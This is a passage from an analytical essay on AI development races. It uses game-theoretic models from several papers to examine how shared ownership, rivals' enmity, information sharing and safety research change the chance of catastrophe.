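| Two teams, which know nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two teams, which know only their own | 67% | 56% | 44% |
| Two teams, which know everyone's | 67% | 42% | 19% |
| Five teams, which know nobody's capability | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Five teams, which know only their own | 83% | 72% | 54% |
| Five teams, which know everyone's | 83% | 67% | 39% |

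In these examples, extra teams either raise the risk or leave it at zero. In the model, they lower it only when μ is high and each team knows just its own capability. Weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, and concludes that consolidation can sometimes help. Shared ownership leaves the number of firms unchanged, so it can have a similar effect only by raising κ.

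Armstrong and colleagues also find, more surprisingly, that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. This matters if shared owners pass on news of each developer's progress. Suppose two separately owned teams know nothing about either team's capability and the chance of disaster is 50%. If a new shared owner then reveals both capabilities to both teams, κ has to reach about 0.37 to bring the risk back to 50%.

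Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI teams were close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers can now compare their released models, but they know less about rivals' unreleased models, which a well-placed investor could tell them about.

### Laggards and safety improvements that backfire

Each team in that model chooses its precautions once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two rivals can wait and learn. The rivals are countries, but companies face much the same incentives. In each period, a rival can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait until it understands more. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them, but both get −1 if either causes a disaster. In this model, more enmity never makes the race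 safer.

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whether a close race is more dangerous depends on the laggard's enmity and capability. A laggard with only moderate enmity, or limited capability, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard with high enmity uses it while behind, because it has little other hope of winning, and the risk falls if it catches up.

A July 2026 experiment with human players had a similar result. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

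Shared owners could make a laggard less desperate by giving it an interest in the leader's success. But they might also move money to the leader, as venture investors did with competing drug startups. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this makes the leader safer by widening its lead, Δ. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it could provoke the laggard to take more risks if it stays in the race.

In their model, safety research can also backfire. In one example, e is 0.3, which corresponds to a κ of 0.7, and one rival is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 25% risk of disaster, both rivals wait. They deploy the weaker version only if the laggard catches up, and by the paper's formulas the overall chance of disaster is about 4%. If researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version to 15%, both rivals deploy it immediately, and the overall chance rises to about 16%.

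This is called risk compensation. Once deployment is safe enough that both rivals would go ahead anyway, further safety improvements do lower the overall risk. Rivals with less enmity are more cautious to begin with, so a safety improvement has to be larger before it helps. A high κ and modest safety advances could therefore work against each other.

### When extra time helps

Gan models the effect of delay directly. In the model, three laboratories develop AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, while 5% always goes to safety research. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

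A laboratory accepts another month of delay if the delay reduces the danger enough. Gan measures danger as the sum of the monthly risks. With separate owners, a month's delay has to lower that sum by 8.3 percentage points to be justified. If the three laboratories maximised their joint profit (κ = 1), a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

Adding κ to Gan's payoffs fills in the cases between. The required reduction, in percentage points, becomes

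[0.75 + 7.5(1 − κ)] / (1 + 2κ).

The 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize, which matters less as κ rises. The denominator grows because each laboratory also counts the harm that a disaster would do to the other two. The formula extends the paper, and the disaster figures for κ = 0.1 and 0.5 are interpolations between Gan's results.

| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
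| Reduction that justifies a month's delay (points) | 8.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| Length of the period (months) | 18 | 23 | 40 | 69 |
| Chance of disaster | 75% | 63% | 28% | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not an estimate of the real danger. If Gan assumes 25% instead, joint-profit maximisation lowers that figure to 4%.

The share of computing spent on safety never changes, so all of the improvement comes from time. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower laboratory knows more when it reaches each level of capability. If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, delay would increase the danger in this model, because the world would spend longer with AI that nobody had learned to control.

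A high κ isn't always necessary for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

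Suppose the disaster rate is the same however far ahead the firms get. If that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint, because either would do better by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, it no longer makes sense for a firm to race regardless of what the other does. Between these two thresholds, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

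In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both held back, but neither can bring that about alone. AI executives describe a similar problem in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An investor that both firms trust could perhaps help by assuring each that the other will hold back, even if the investor's stakes are too small to raise κ much. Such assurances would be coordination between competitors, which carries legal risks.

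In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each firm makes a single choice, knowing a rival's capability encourages firms to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite effect when firms can respond to each other, because the same knowledge lets them detect and punish a firm that speeds up. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, since a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Shared owners who pass on information are therefore more likely to help if the developers already have some understanding about pace.

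### What owners would lose in a disaster

Shared ownership makes developers more careful by improving what their investors receive when a safe rival wins, not by increasing their losses in a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' model already assumes that every team loses everything in a disaster. Without shared ownership (κ = 0), a runner-up also ends up with nothing when a safe rival wins, so it has nothing to lose by gambling. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, once a market has enough firms, they race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value for them.

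The objection has more force if a disaster would destroy things other than AI companies. Suppose an owner would also lose assets worth D times the winner's prize. Enmity then becomes

e = (1 − κ) / (1 + D).

An owner with D = 4 has an enmity of 0.2 even at κ = 0, the same as an owner with κ = 0.8 and nothing else to lose. A fund that owns the whole stock market has a large D, which may matter more for safety than its shares in rival developers. A founder who expects to die in the catastrophe also has a large D. If the founders who control a developer already expect this, common owners can add little caution.

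κ also cannot remove enmity unrelated to money. A founder who believes that a rival would misuse powerful AI may want to win regardless of who collects the profits.

Limited liability is a more serious problem for accidents that would not end the world. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a faulty model ruined a developer worth $1 trillion and did $5 trillion of damage to other people, the developer's shareholders would lose only $1 trillion. Raising κ makes the developer take account of losses at rivals, but not the rest of the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties.

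Diversification can even reduce caution about this kind of accident. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company has good reason to fear its collapse. An investor with equal stakes in three companies loses a third of the portfolio if one collapses, and may recover part of the loss if customers move to the other two.

### Safety research as a shared good

Shared owners could also pay for safety research that every developer uses. Suppose a new method costs $150 million and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. If three developers are worth $1 trillion each, the method is worth $100 million to each of them, so none would pay for it alone. If each developer gave its rivals' value half the weight of its own (κ = 0.5), the method would be worth $200 million to it, and it would fund the research provided the others adopted the method too.

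The case for shared ownership is stronger for safety than for capabilities, because a developer usually loses fewer customers by giving a rival a method that prevents disasters than by giving it one that improves the rival's products. But the distinction isn't always clear, since a test for dangerous abilities can also reveal profitable ones.

The owners' interest is still tiny compared with everyone else's. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 per person in the United States. At that rate, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion to the whole population. The benefit to an owner of all three developers would be $300 million, less than a thousandth as much. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk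 is justified in most of the scenarios considered, but shared owners have no financial reason to spend close to the socially best amount.

Developers would also offset some of the benefit of shared safety research by racing faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of disaster from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept to their original speed. They speed up instead, so it falls only to 66%. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing on safety, five times as much as before, lowers the risk to 54%. Combining that requirement with joint-profit maximisation lowers it to 4%. Shared safety research therefore reduces risk much more when something also restrains the race.

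The larger danger is that shared owners would spread capabilities along with safety methods, or before them. In the example with a lead of 0.2, raising κ from 0 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. If the owners' pooling of knowledge also halves the lead, the safety level returns to 0.2. Capabilities may well spread faster, because a developer can sell a better product immediately, while the main benefit of a safety method is preventing something that might never have happened.

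Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about complete sharing. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that maximises their joint profit. The models differ because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, equally capable teams can still win by skipping precautions. Gan's result also depends on complete sharing. Laboratories would race again if they published late or kept some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. If a shared owner passed on occasional discoveries, the effect would be much closer to narrowing the lead between laboratories than to Gan's ideal.

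Owners could give developers access to knowledge on the condition that they show restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can be self-enforcing because each side loses something by breaking it. When the reward for being ahead is high, the deal works only if the gap between the rivals is within certain limits.

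Developers don't need common shareholders to work together on safety. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to safety audits and regular meetings on standards, though Gan points out that it doesn't limit their speed. But Lawfare reports that AI companies fear an antitrust investigation if they cooperate. Shared owners would not remove that risk and might make cooperation look more suspicious.

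An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, proposes that developers set up and jointly own a mutual insurance company, police one another through it and collaborate on safety research. Each member would bear part of the cost of the others' accidents without gaining a share of their profits, so it would have a reason to help rivals with safety but no new reason to compete less for customers. However, the insurer could pay only for accidents that it and its members survive, so it could not cover the disasters in these models.
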